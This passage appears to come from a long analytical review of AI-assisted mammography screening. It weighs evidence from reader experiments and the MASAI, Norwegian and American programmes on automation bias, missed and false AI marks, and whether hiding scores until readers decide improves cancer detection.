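Readers in Milan followed wrong advice almost as often when it came after their own reading as when it came first (33.9% and 36.1%, a difference of 4 readings out of 180). With so few readings, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 12 percentage points better to 8 points worse, so reading unaided first could have a substantial benefit or do modest harm. The interval would probably be wider if it accounted for the same six people making all the readings.

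The two percentages also measure slightly different errors. When the advice came second, the researchers counted only readers who abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one. If 86.2% of first readings were correct, as in the unaided session, about 155 of the 180 answers could have changed for the worse, and 61 of those (39%) did. When the advice came first, the 36.1% may include readers who would have chosen the same wrong category without any advice. Correcting for both differences would make reading first look even less effective.

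The Milan researchers recommend an initial unaided reading, with a written record of the reader's impression, and Pesapane gives residents the same advice, but the Milan experiment provides little support for it as a protection against anchoring. A radiologist who chooses category 4 and then sees a 3 from the AI may decide that the case was borderline all along and change the answer. The written record would show the change but wouldn't prevent it.

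Reading the images before seeing the software's output could still keep readers from searching less when the software marks nothing. The Milan experiment didn't measure this effect separately. The benefit should be largest for cancers that the software misses completely, but Milan's altered recommendations were only one category off. Every Milan reader had also seen all 200 examinations unaided in the first session, which may have reduced the difference between reading first and seeing the advice first.

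The 2023 experiment also suggests that studying the images first is not enough to protect a reader's judgment. The radiologists tended to open the AI's suggestion in the second half of the time they spent on a mammogram, so they had usually studied the images by then, but wrong suggestions still misled them. However, they did not have to enter a decision before seeing the suggestion. The Milan readers did give an initial reading, so their results are a better test of requiring one.

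Studies of older, less accurate software support the concern about search. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research in which poorly performing detection software harmed mammogram reading when its marks were visible from the start. They also cite a study of lung nodules on CT scans, in which radiologists who saw the marks while reading worked faster than unaided radiologists but found fewer nodules.

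The usual objection to an unaided first reading is that it takes more time. *Who Goes First?* (Lungren, 2022) describes a radiology experiment that compared showing AI output at the start with showing it only after a provisional decision. Requiring the provisional decision did not lengthen the task, which surprised the researchers. This weakens the objection, but doesn't show that an unaided first reading would add no time in screening, where a reader may spend less than 30 seconds on an examination. An extra 5 seconds per examination would matter to someone who reads hundreds in a week.

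A reading protocol can also delay only part of the AI output. In the Swedish MASAI trial, according to Conti and colleagues, readers looked at the examination first without marks and then with them. They could see the examination score while reading, so it could still influence their judgment, although the marks could not affect their initial search.

### A trial that could settle it

A trial could test heatmaps and the order of display together, using cases the software itself got wrong. The heatmaps and recommendations would then come from the same calculation, as they do in a clinic. This would remove the main doubt about the Milan result.

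Suppose 24 screening radiologists each read four sets of 300 examinations, with a different display for each set:

| | No heatmap | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Output visible from the start | Set A | Set B |
| Output locked until the reader enters a decision | Set C | Set D |

The researchers would rotate the sets and the order of the displays among readers, so that each set appeared equally often with each display and practice affected all four displays equally. No reader would see the same examination twice, so remembering an examination could not affect the results. Readers would decide whether to recall each woman, and the researchers would check those decisions against biopsy or follow-up.

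Each set would include 30 examinations on which the software was wrong, with 15 missed cancers and 15 false alarms. This 10% error rate is higher than readers would expect from good software, but much lower than in Milan. Each display would produce 720 readings with wrong output. If every reading were independent, it would take about 330 readings per display to detect a fall from 36% to 26% in the share of wrong advice that readers follow. The remaining readings would allow for similarities between readings by the same person or of the same examination. At 30 seconds per examination, each radiologist would spend about ten hours reading.

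The main result should be how many cancers readers miss and how many healthy women they recall with each display, including in cases where the software was right. Counting only cases where the software was wrong would favour a procedure that made readers ignore all advice. Readers' first decisions, locked before they see the score, would provide an unaided baseline for every set and show whether reading first protects the search for cancers, the later judgment, or neither.

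The same data could test a stricter rule, under which readers may add a recall after seeing the output but may not withdraw one. The researchers would count a woman as recalled if either the first or the final decision was to recall her. This rule would stop readers from dropping a correct suspicion because of the output, but would keep every false alarm from the first reading. Readers who knew they couldn't withdraw a recall might also hesitate to enter one, so a screening programme would need to test the rule in practice before adopting it.

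## Whether a missing mark does more harm than a false one

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested screening readers on errors that real software made. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases without software and, six weeks later, the same cases with Lunit's software at its usual threshold of 10. An eye tracker recorded where they looked.

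The researchers deliberately included many software errors in the test set. The software had correctly marked 26 of the 40 cancers and missed 14. It had falsely marked 14 of the 20 cases without cancer.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software (10 cancers found) to 39% with it (five or six found). On the 14 falsely marked cases, their median specificity rose from 21% without the software (three women correctly cleared) to 39% with it (five or six cleared). Both changes were statistically significant.

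Supporters of withholding the score would predict the fall in sensitivity. The rise in specificity is harder to explain, because a false mark should make a healthy breast look more suspicious.

### What the readers did with their eyes and their time

On the cancers the software missed, readers paused their gaze slightly less often with the software than without it (0.44 versus 0.47 fixations per second). On the cases it falsely marked, each pause was slightly shorter with the software (0.54 versus 0.56 seconds). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the shorter pauses for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract and Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) both report them for the falsely marked cases. Hall quotes the researchers, who interpret the result as a "quicker, more superficial review" of false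 marks.

Taib and colleagues interpret the less frequent pauses as reduced search effort. But the change is very small, less than one pause in a 25-second reading, while readers lost four or five of 14 cancers. The average over the whole case may hide a bigger change at the lesion, since skipping one patch of the breast hardly alters the overall rate. Alternatively, readers may have looked at the lesion as usual and judged it less suspicious because it had no mark. In the Dutch eye-tracking study, readers had looked at most of the cancers they missed, which supports the second explanation.

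According to Hall, the researchers found changes in visual search only when the software was wrong. Readers had no obvious way to tell when it was wrong, because an unmarked breast looks the same whether or not the software has missed something. The test set had only six cases that the software correctly left unmarked, so a similar change in those cases could easily have gone unnoticed.

Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for those with four or more. The marks may not account for all of the extra time, because a breast with four marks probably has more to examine.

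### Why false marks seemed to help

One published example suggests an explanation. On a normal mammogram, the software marked the left breast in both views, with a score of 35 out of 100 each time, and the right breast in one view, with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall when they worked alone, but only two did with the software. Although the marks draw attention to the left breast, a reader who already found it suspicious may have been reassured by the low score.

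If this is right, the readers were anchoring on the score, which in this case led them to the correct answer. The same anchoring would do harm if the region contained a cancer with a score of 35. The rise in specificity therefore doesn't show that readers can tell false marks from true ones, because they may dismiss low-scoring marks of both kinds. Researchers could check this by comparing recall rates for women with and without cancer whose marks have the same score.

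Readers may also have dismissed suspicious but cancer-free places because the software left them unmarked. In that case, the missing marks would have raised specificity in the same way that they lowered sensitivity, and the false marks would have contributed little to the increase.

The order of the sessions offers another possible explanation. Everyone read without the software first, and by the second session the readers may have become less willing to recall women, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. In Stockholm, where Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used the same order and the same six-week gap, radiologists also recalled fewer women with cancer and fewer without it in the second session.

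By a rough calculation, such a shift could explain about 20 of the 32 percentage points by which sensitivity fell, leaving about 12 for the missing marks. On the falsely marked cases, the typical reader's odds of recalling a woman fell by 58%, from 11:3 to about 8.5:5.5. The same proportional drop on the missed cancers would have lowered sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. The missing marks' share would be larger if low scores caused some of the improvement in specificity, and smaller if the false marks led some readers to recall women and so hid part of a larger general shift.

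The falsely marked cases were also unusually difficult. Readers working alone recalled 11 of these 14 healthy women, whereas fewer than 3% of healthy women are recalled under Norwegian double reading. The false marks could therefore turn only three correct decisions into wrong ones.

False marks did harm in experiments with older detection software and in the Munich brain-scan experiment by Kim and colleagues, where they misled mainly inexperienced readers. The Nottingham result may therefore apply only to experienced readers who see a score beside each mark.

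### How often software leaves a cancer unmarked

The harm from missing marks in a screening programme depends on how many cancers the software misses. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening mammography*, reviewed seven studies with 447,676 examinations. Their pooled estimate for missed cancers looks tiny, at 0.12% when only Transpara scores above 9 count as positive. But this is a share of all examinations, and more than 99% of those involve no cancer. The counts from the individual studies give the share of cancers missed:

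| Country | Transpara version | Positive if score is above | Cancers missed | False alarms, as a share of all examinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1.4.0 | 5 | 7 of 68 (10%) | 46% |
| Denmark | 1.7.0 | 5 | 105 of 1,118 (9%) | 37% |
| Germany | 1.6.0 | 7 | 9 of 114 (8%) | 34% |
| Spain | 1.6.0 | 7 | 13 of 113 (12%) | 28% |
| Norway | 1.7.0 | 9 | 212 of 957 (22%) | 9% |

The Swedish and German studies counted only cancers found at screening, while the others also counted interval cancers. This matters because a missing mark can't make readers miss a cancer they wouldn't have found anyway. All 13 of the Spanish misses were interval cancers, as were 113 of the 212 Norwegian misses. Transpara missed 99 (13%) of the 752 cancers that Norwegian readers had detected without software.

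Lunit's software did slightly better in Korean screening. Yee reports in *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* that, at the threshold of 10, the software missed 15 of 148 cancers (10.1%) among 24,543 women. Radiologists detected 12 of those 15, so most were visible to a person.

Miss rates are higher in other groups of patients. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a study of 1,097 invasive cancers in which software missed 14%, counting a mark in the wrong place as a miss. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the software missed. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* found that the software missed 40% of cancers that breast cancer survivors developed in the other breast.

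A cancer that scores below a study's threshold may still have a mark. In the Norwegian project behind *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, examinations that scored 8 or higher had marks and those that scored 1 to 7 did not. Of 949 screen-detected cancers, 26 (3%) scored 7 or lower and so had no mark. Another 43 scored 8 or 9, so a reader would have seen a mark, but with a less alarming score.

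Four radiologists reviewed 24 of the 26 low-scoring cancers. Fourteen were new since the previous mammogram and five were asymmetries that had grown. The software did not compare images over time, which probably explains why it scored them low. Readers can find such cancers by comparing the new images with the old ones, but only if they still do so when the software marks nothing.

Six of the seven cancers missed in the Swedish study were spiky-edged masses, a classic sign of cancer, though all six were in dense breasts.

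### The net effect on sensitivity

If the software leaves a share *m* of cancers unmarked, and readers lose 32 percentage points of sensitivity on those, the loss across all cancers is 32*m* points. The marks on the other cancers have to make up for it. If they raise sensitivity there by *g* points, the net change is:

(1 − *m*) × *g* − 32 × *m*

The figure of 32 comes from the Nottingham experiment. The Dutch eye-tracking study gives a rough value of 5.5 points for *g*, because its software scored nearly all the cancers high.

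| Cancers left unmarked | Loss from missing marks | Gain needed on marked cancers to break even | Net change if the gain is 5.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.0 | 1.0 | +4.4 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.6 | +1.8 |
| 13% | 4.2 | 4.8 | +0.6 |
| 40% | 12.8 | 21.3 | −9.5 |

If the AI leaves 10% to 13% of cancers unmarked, a single reader would do slightly better with it than without it. That benefit disappears when about 15% are unmarked, a level that a clinic following many breast cancer survivors could easily exceed.

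If two readers both saw the marks and their misses were independent, the pair would find 63% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 92% without the software. They would gain less than 2 points on the marked cancers, because two unaided readers already find nearly all of them. With 10% of cancers unmarked, the pair's sensitivity would fall by about 1.3 points, even though each reader's had risen by 1.8. Because real readers' misses overlap, the true change for a pair is probably between that fall and that rise.

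All of these results depend heavily on the 32-point drop, which was measured with ten readers and 14 cancers. If the missing marks caused only 12 points of the drop, the loss with 10% of cancers unmarked would be 1.2 points, and a single reader would gain almost 4. The Dutch gain of 5.5 points wasn't statistically significant and came from different software.

As in the Cologne experiment, the artificial conditions could make the effect look smaller or larger than it would be in a clinic. Of the 20 cases that the software called negative in the Nottingham test set, 14 had cancer, compared with about 1 in 1,500 in Korean screening, where readers have much more reason to trust an unmarked examination. The Nottingham readers also had little experience reading with AI.

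The share of unmarked cancers can also change when a department updates its software or replaces its mammography machine. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its software on a separate set of cases representative of its own population. Such a test would give a department its own value of *m*.

### What false marks look like in ordinary screening

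False marks greatly outnumber missing ones. In the Korean programme, only 8.7% of the 1,535 examinations flagged by the software involved cancer. How much harm the false marks do depends on whether readers can dismiss them.

Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI) on screening mammograms*, studied 120 Norwegian examinations that scored in the top 5% on both Lunit's software and a Norwegian research model. None of the women developed cancer in the following six years. About 70% of the examinations had marks on calcifications alone, mostly faint, indistinct specks. None had a mark on a spiky-edged mass, which was the most common feature in a comparison group of 120 high-scoring cancers. A typical false mark therefore looks different from a typical cancer, which should help readers dismiss it.

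Two radiologists then scored the 120 examinations on the Norwegian five-point scale. They scored 56 of 60 as normal when they had earlier mammograms, but only 35 of 60 when they did not. The other 29 examinations would have gone to a consensus meeting, even though the reviewers knew that none of the women had cancer. Both original readers, who had no marks, had called all of these examinations normal.

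This suggests that marks can make experienced radiologists more suspicious of healthy breasts, contrary to the Nottingham result, and that earlier mammograms protect against this effect. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because Martiniussen and colleagues selected examinations that the original readers had called normal, and a fresh reading could only raise those scores.

When a cancer gets a high score, the mark is usually in the right place. In the Norwegian location review, Transpara marked the correct spot in at least one view for all 126 screen-detected cancers with a score of 10, and in both views for 100 of them. *Performance of Two Deep Learning–based AI Models for Breast Cancer Detection* also found correct marks on all the screen-detected cancers that both models identified. These results are better than the 80% to 87% at Johns Hopkins, probably because the Norwegian reviews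 left out cancers with lower scores.

Interval cancers are harder to mark correctly. Transpara marked the correct location in 93 of 120 cancers whose previous screening examination had scored 10, but in both views in only 26. The marks were misplaced in the other 27, and in 19 of those, radiologists who knew where the cancer later appeared could see no sign of it on the screening images. Most of these misplaced marks therefore did not distract from a cancer that a reader could have found.

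### Putting the two errors on one scale

The Korean figures can be used to compare the total harm from missing and false marks. Among 10,000 women, about 60 would have cancer. The software would miss 6 of these cancers and flag about 570 healthy women. If readers' sensitivity on the 6 missed cancers falls by 32 percentage points, the programme finds about two fewer cancers.

Under the illustrative 2% rule, a missed cancer counts as 49 times as bad as a needless recall, so two missed cancers do as much harm as about 96 needless recalls. False marks would do that much harm only if they led readers to recall an extra 17% of the 570 women. In the Nottingham experiment, recalls of falsely marked women fell. An earlier experiment with much less accurate software suggests a rise of only about 9 percentage points. On these assumptions, missing marks do more harm than false ones.

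The conclusion that missing marks do more harm is less secure if they lower readers' sensitivity by only 12 points. False marks would then do as much harm if they raised recalls of the marked women by about 6 points, which is quite possible when readers are less experienced or have no earlier mammograms for comparison.

Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors choose algorithms and thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers may be able to dismiss false marks. They add that the number of marks should not increase, because reading times were longer when there were more marks. A better algorithm could meet both conditions, but lowering an existing algorithm's threshold always adds marks.

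The extra reading time would probably be a minor problem. If an extra 8% of examinations had marks and each took nine seconds longer, the average reading would lengthen by less than a second. A more serious problem is that every cancer a lower threshold added would have a very low score. If Lunit's threshold dropped from 10 to 5, a newly marked cancer would have a number between 5 and 10 beside it. If low numbers reassure readers, as the Nottingham example suggests, many would look at the mark and dismiss it. Marks without numbers might work better for these lesions, but readers would lose the reassurance that may have helped them clear healthy women.

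### Marks that prove right years later

Some false marks are on the site of a future cancer. Martiniussen and colleagues studied earlier mammograms from 281 women whose cancer was found at screening and who had attended the two previous rounds. Lunit's software had given 43 of these women a score in the top 10% at both earlier screenings. It had marked the site of the later cancer in 26 of the 43 (61%) four years before diagnosis and in 35 (81%) two years before. For the 47 women the Norwegian research model had scored highly, the figures were 57% and 75%.

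If a reader dismissed one of these marks four years before diagnosis, a study with two or three years of follow-up could count the mark as a false positive and the dismissal as correct. The Nottingham study followed women for three years, so a few of the 14 marks it counted as false could in principle have been early signs of cancer.

Even so, recalling these women might not have led to an earlier diagnosis. Two radiologists who knew where each cancer would appear reviewed the images from four years before diagnosis that the AI had marked correctly. In 89% of them, they saw nothing at that spot or only a non-specific sign that would probably not have led to recall. A recalled woman might have had further X-rays and an ultrasound that showed no reason for a biopsy.

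The researchers chose women they knew had later developed cancer and whose scores had been high twice, so the 61% is also not the chance that a mark on a healthy woman predicts cancer. About 93% of all examinations in the top 10% do not represent cancer. The Norwegian location review estimates that recalling every woman with a Transpara score of 10 would raise the recall rate to between two and four times its current level.

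A high score can therefore be informative about a woman's future risk without giving the reader enough reason to recall her now. The display doesn't distinguish future risk from grounds for immediate recall. Both Norwegian teams suggest that programmes could instead offer women with high scores more frequent screening or other types of scan, though this would add to costs and workload.

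## Screening programmes in which readers saw the score

Several screening programmes have shown readers the software's output during routine work, where the software errs less often than in the reader experiments and decisions affect real patients. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) provides the strongest evidence because it assigned women at random.

### How the MASAI trial worked

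Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, and all but two had more than five years' experience. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's examinations to read.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe what changed in the software group:

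- One radiologist read each examination with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each examination with a score of 10.
- Readers saw the examination score every time, both in the worklist and next to the images.
- For scores of 8 to 10, readers could also see marks and region scores. The workstation hid these at first, and readers had instructions to switch them on at the end of their reading.
- The worklist flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest scores. Readers had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

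The delay before the marks appeared therefore depended on readers following an instruction.

In both groups, the second reader could see the first reader's assessment, which is normal practice in the region. Because the readers weren't independent, the trial can't test whether a shared display makes two independent readers miss the same cancers.

### What readers did at each score

Lång and colleagues broke down the results for the first 39,996 women in the software group. The row for scores of 10 outside the top 1% was calculated by subtraction from their figures.

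| Examination score | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 2% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 (2.9%) | 30 | 17% |
| 10, outside the top 1% | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
| 10, in the top 1% | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |

The 1% of examinations with the highest scores contained more than half of the cancers that readers found. Among examinations with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists found about one cancer for every 5,000 they read.

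The last row is the most informative about whether readers deferred to the scores. They had been told to recall women with scores in the top 1% unless the software was obviously wrong, but they did not recall 301 of the 490, so they were not following high scores blindly. Recalling all 490 would have raised the group's recall rate from 2.2% to 2.9%.

The score may still have influenced the radiologists. Measuring its effect would require knowing how many of the same 490 women they would have recalled without seeing it. If they would have recalled 25%, for example, the score and the instruction raised recalls considerably. The control group could have supplied a comparison, but the researchers did not run the software on its mammograms. A reader who resists a high score might also still be swayed by a low one.

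The first row shows that readers recalled 259 women with scores in the lowest band, and 6 of them (2.3%) had cancer. By the illustrative 2% rule, the average recall was only just worthwhile, and many individual recalls probably were not.

Some of these women had reported a lump or another symptom, which the software could not take into account. Symptoms led to 114 of the 440 recalls at scores of 1 to 9. But even if all 114 were in the lowest band, the other 145 recalls in that band were because of something readers saw on the images. Readers seem to have given the low score less weight than the rule recommends, as the radiologists in the American chest X-ray experiment did with their software. That caution leads to some false alarms but also protects women whose cancers the software has scored too low.

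### More cancers found with fewer readings

The table combines the detection results from Hernström and colleagues with the final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
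| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Readers who used the software found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) while doing 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the ducts or lobules where they began. None of the extra in situ cancers in the ducts was low-grade, the type least likely to ever cause harm.

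The gap in cancer detection between the groups widened during the trial. In the 2023 analysis, the software group had 20% more detected cancers than the control group. Subtracting the 2023 counts from the final counts leaves 94 cancers among the last 13,000 or so women in the software group and 59 among a similar number in the control group, a difference of about 57%. Late diagnoses in women who had joined earlier probably inflate both counts. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had become used to the software, and perhaps trusted it more after seeing recalled women turn out to have cancer.

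The recall figures don't show much growth in trust. Readers recalled 38.6% of the top 1% in the first part of the trial and about 40% in the remainder. The widening gap could also be due to chance. If trust did grow, it might not remain helpful, and Lång and colleagues warn that readers could come to rely too much on the software.

### What the interval cancers prove

The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, explains in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* that researchers use this rate as a substitute for breast cancer deaths, which take much longer to count.

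The software group had 12% fewer interval cancers than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, because the software would save so many readings. The upper limit of 18% is just inside that margin, so the trial showed that the new procedure was non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse.

The MASAI trial did not show that the procedure reduces interval cancers. A difference this large would often arise by chance if the two procedures were equally good (P = 0.41). Some accounts do not make this clear. ScreenPoint Medical's *MASAI RCT* (2026) announced a 12% reduction, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI and Interval Breast Cancer*, wrote of "significant decreases". If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each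 group to have a good chance of detecting it.

ScreenPoint also reported 27% fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 versus 59). The rough 95% confidence interval runs from 51% fewer to 8% more, so the result is encouraging but could be due to chance.

The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant (P = 0.031), but part of it came from finding 76 more cancers at screening, which raises sensitivity even if interval cancers don't fall. With the control group's 93 interval cancers, the software group's sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

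The software group had 76 more cancers detected at screening and only about 11 fewer afterwards. Some of the other 65 or so would probably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others might never have caused symptoms, and some of the difference may be due to chance. Results from the next screening round could help to separate these explanations, because finding cancers earlier should leave fewer to find in that round.

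### Separating the display from the sorting

The software group differed from the control group in how many people read each examination, what they saw and what they were told to do. The trial tested these differences together, so its results don't show how much the display contributed. In principle, readers might have done just as well, or better, with the same sorting and no visible scores.

A rough calculation suggests that sorting wasn't the main source of the extra cancers. Examinations that scored 10 had two readers in the software group, as all examinations did in the control group. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software version in which 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening scored 10. At that rate, about 177 to 183 of the control group's 203 cancers in the 2023 analysis would have scored 10. The software group had 208 cancers with that score, so roughly 25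 to 31 of its 41 extra cancers were probably among examinations that scored 10.

If so, most of the gain came from giving readers the score, the marks, the flag on the top 1% and the instruction that went with it. The estimate is shaky because the earlier studies took place in other programmes, and because the software gave a score of 10 to only 7% of the Swedish examinations instead of the intended 10%. It also doesn't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks. Radiologists might have found as many extra cancers with the marks but no score.

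Lång and colleagues plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can reanalyse them with newer software. Researchers could also use the archive for a better test, by running the original version on the control group's images and comparing the two groups' recalls and cancers at each score. At a score of 10, any difference would come from the software's output and the accompanying instructions. To isolate the effect of the display completely, a new trial would have to sort both groups' mammograms in the same way and hide the output from one group's readers.

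A Spanish programme came closer to testing the display without sorting, because it kept double reading for everyone and gave the readers software support. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* reports that detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls from 5.4% to 6.1%. About half of the 11,998 women had tomosynthesis. For those with ordinary mammograms, detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 and recalls from 6.2% to 6.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. The women in the comparison group were similar but were screened in earlier years, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

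### Whether steady false alarms rule out harmful bias

Lång and colleagues concluded in 2023 that access to the scores and marks "did not seem to introduce a detrimental automation bias", because the false positive rate had not changed, but that is weak support for their conclusion.

Different influences on the false positive rate can cancel out. Lång and colleagues note that single reading leads to fewer false alarms than double reading, and 92% of the software group's examinations had a single reader. If single reading prevented some false alarms while the marks and high scores caused an equal number, the total would stay the same.

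Automation bias can also make readers miss cancers, and counting false alarms doesn't reveal those misses. In the Nottingham experiment, readers found fewer of the cancers that the software had missed, but they also raised fewer false alarms.

The final results provide better evidence, since missed cancers tend to become interval cancers, and these did not increase overall. But a total can hide harm at low scores if there is a larger benefit at high ones. In the earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, 45% of interval cancers had scored 10 at screening. If the same was true of the control group's 93 interval cancers, about 42 had scored 10 and 51 had scored lower. The software group's total of 82 could then have come about in very different ways:

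| | Interval cancers at score 10 | Interval cancers at lower scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group (estimated) | 42 | 51 | 93 |
| Display helps at score 10, no effect elsewhere | 31 | 51 | 82 |
| Display helps more at score 10, harms elsewhere | 20 | 62 | 82 |

In the last row, readers who trust low scores miss 11 more cancers, and the trial's main result looks exactly the same.

The number of cancers found at low scores shows no sign of such harm. In the Norwegian review of marks, 3% of cancers found at screening had scored 7 or lower. If the same share applied to the 203 cancers in the control group, two readers without software would have found about six with scores that low. One reader who could see the low score also found six. But these numbers are too small to rule out the loss of a few cancers.

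Invasive lobular cancer, which can be subtle on a mammogram, is a possible exception to the generally good results. Hernström and colleagues report that readers found 31 such cancers with the software and 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.23). Readers would be expected to find fewer if the software gave these cancers low scores and readers trusted those scores, but Hernström and colleagues cite a retrospective study that did not find lower scores for lobular cancers.

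Readers can also do harm by dismissing correct advice. Over the whole trial, they decided against recall for about 400 of the 655 women in the top 1%. By the 2% rule, they were too quick to overrule the software if more than about 8 of those 400 women had cancer, as would be the case if the group accounted for more than 8 of the 82 interval cancers.

The trial's other main limitation is that it took place in one reading unit, with experienced radiologists, a low recall rate and a single make of mammography machine. Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society funded the trial, and ScreenPoint gave it technical support. In the 2023 report, Lång declared an advisory role at Siemens Healthineers, and Solveig Hofvind declared that the Norwegian screening programme, which she heads, had a research agreement with ScreenPoint.

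### American generalists with a second check

Readers in MASAI could discuss difficult cases with colleagues in their unit. Showing the score might matter more in the United States, where one radiologist usually decides alone and general radiologists interpret about 70% of screening mammograms.

In July 2026, researchers published results for 60 general radiologists and 35 breast imaging specialists at 109 American sites. The general radiologists lacked specialist training but had more experience, a median of 19 years compared with 11 for the specialists, as Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*.

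The study compared radiologists' readings of tomosynthesis examinations with and without software made by the American company DeepHealth. They read in the usual way from September 2021 to May 2022, took two months to get used to the software, and then read with it from August to December 2022. The software showed one of four categories of suspicion for each examination (minimal, low, intermediate or high) and drew boxes around suspicious lesions.

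The general radiologists' detection rate rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations, after adjustment for differences between patients and readers. Their recall rate rose from 9.06% to 10.40%. Taken at face value, these figures mean about one extra cancer for every 11 extra recalls, which is a good result by the 2% rule. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025), an earlier summary of the same data, reports that the specialists' detection rate rose from 4.47 to 4.76 per 1,000 with the software, which was not a statistically significant change.

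The general radiologists had help from breast specialists as well as the software's output, so this supports showing them the output less strongly than it appears to. If the software's score exceeded a threshold and the radiologist did not recall the woman, a breast specialist reviewed the examination. If the specialist found it suspicious, the two discussed it and the first radiologist made the final decision.

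*Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow* (Louis, Wakelin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same deployment for all readers combined. Cancer detection rose from 4.59 to 5.58 per 1,000 examinations, and the recall rate rose from 10.6% to 11.1%. Specialists gave a second look to 16,763 examinations, 8% of the total. The rise in detection amounts to about 207 extra cancers, or one for every 81 examinations the specialists reviewed. The specialists could plausibly have found all of these cancers, in which case showing readers the score contributed nothing to the rise. Louis and colleagues say they could not separate the two effects.

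Knowing about the second check may also have changed the first reading. A radiologist might recall a woman with a high category to avoid a query from a colleague, or read less carefully because someone else would catch a mistake. According to Hall, the researchers acknowledge that awareness of the check may have influenced recall rates.

An earlier laboratory study, cited by Louis and colleagues, gives some reason to think the display helped. With the same software but no second check, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 80.8% to 89.6%, while specificity hardly changed (75.1% and 76.0%). But that specificity is far below what readers achieve in ordinary screening, so the gain in sensitivity may not carry over.

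Detection may also have risen between the periods because more of the women screened in the second period had cancer, for reasons unrelated to the software. Louis and colleagues found that the cancers in both periods were spread similarly across the software's four categories. If the display or the second check had caused the rise, most of the extra cancers should have been in the higher categories, increasing those categories' share. However, the study could have missed such an increase. If 80% of cancers were in those categories at first and all the extra ones were too, the share would rise only to 84%. The similar spread is therefore only weak evidence that something else caused the rise.

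In both periods, radiologists had access to ImageChecker, the older detection software whose errors misled British readers two decades earlier, so the baseline wasn't unaided reading either. Without follow-up data on missed cancers, the researchers could not calculate sensitivity or check whether low categories had falsely reassured readers.

All nine authors named on the report by Louis and colleagues were employees, shareholders or consultants of DeepHealth. They include all eight who wrote the earlier summary on general radiologists and specialists. The company owns the underlying data, so outside researchers can't readily check the analysis.

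### Specialists who also found more

Specialists did benefit in another American study of tomosynthesis, led by Kathy Schilling in Florida. *Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection Without Increasing Recall Rate* (Hall, 2026) describes a retrospective comparison of 54,440 examinations read without AI and 48,742 read with ProFound AI, a product of iCAD and RadNet. Dedicated breast radiologists could see the software's output while they read. Hall does not mention a second check like the one used at the DeepHealth sites, so the study is a more direct test of showing the output to readers.

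Readers detected 6.23 cancers per 1,000 without the software and 7.57 with it, a rise of 22%, while the recall rate was almost identical (6.97% and 6.96%). The invasive cancers found with the software averaged 10.7 mm, compared with 12.2 mm without it. Readers found about 48 lobular cancers with the software and 24 without, the opposite of the Swedish pattern.

The two sets of women were not randomised, so some of the difference could be due to differences between the women screened. The rates also do not measure cancers that readers missed in either set. Hall reports that the researchers acknowledged using a single AI product and a single mammography vendor, but does not say whether they had financial ties to either company.

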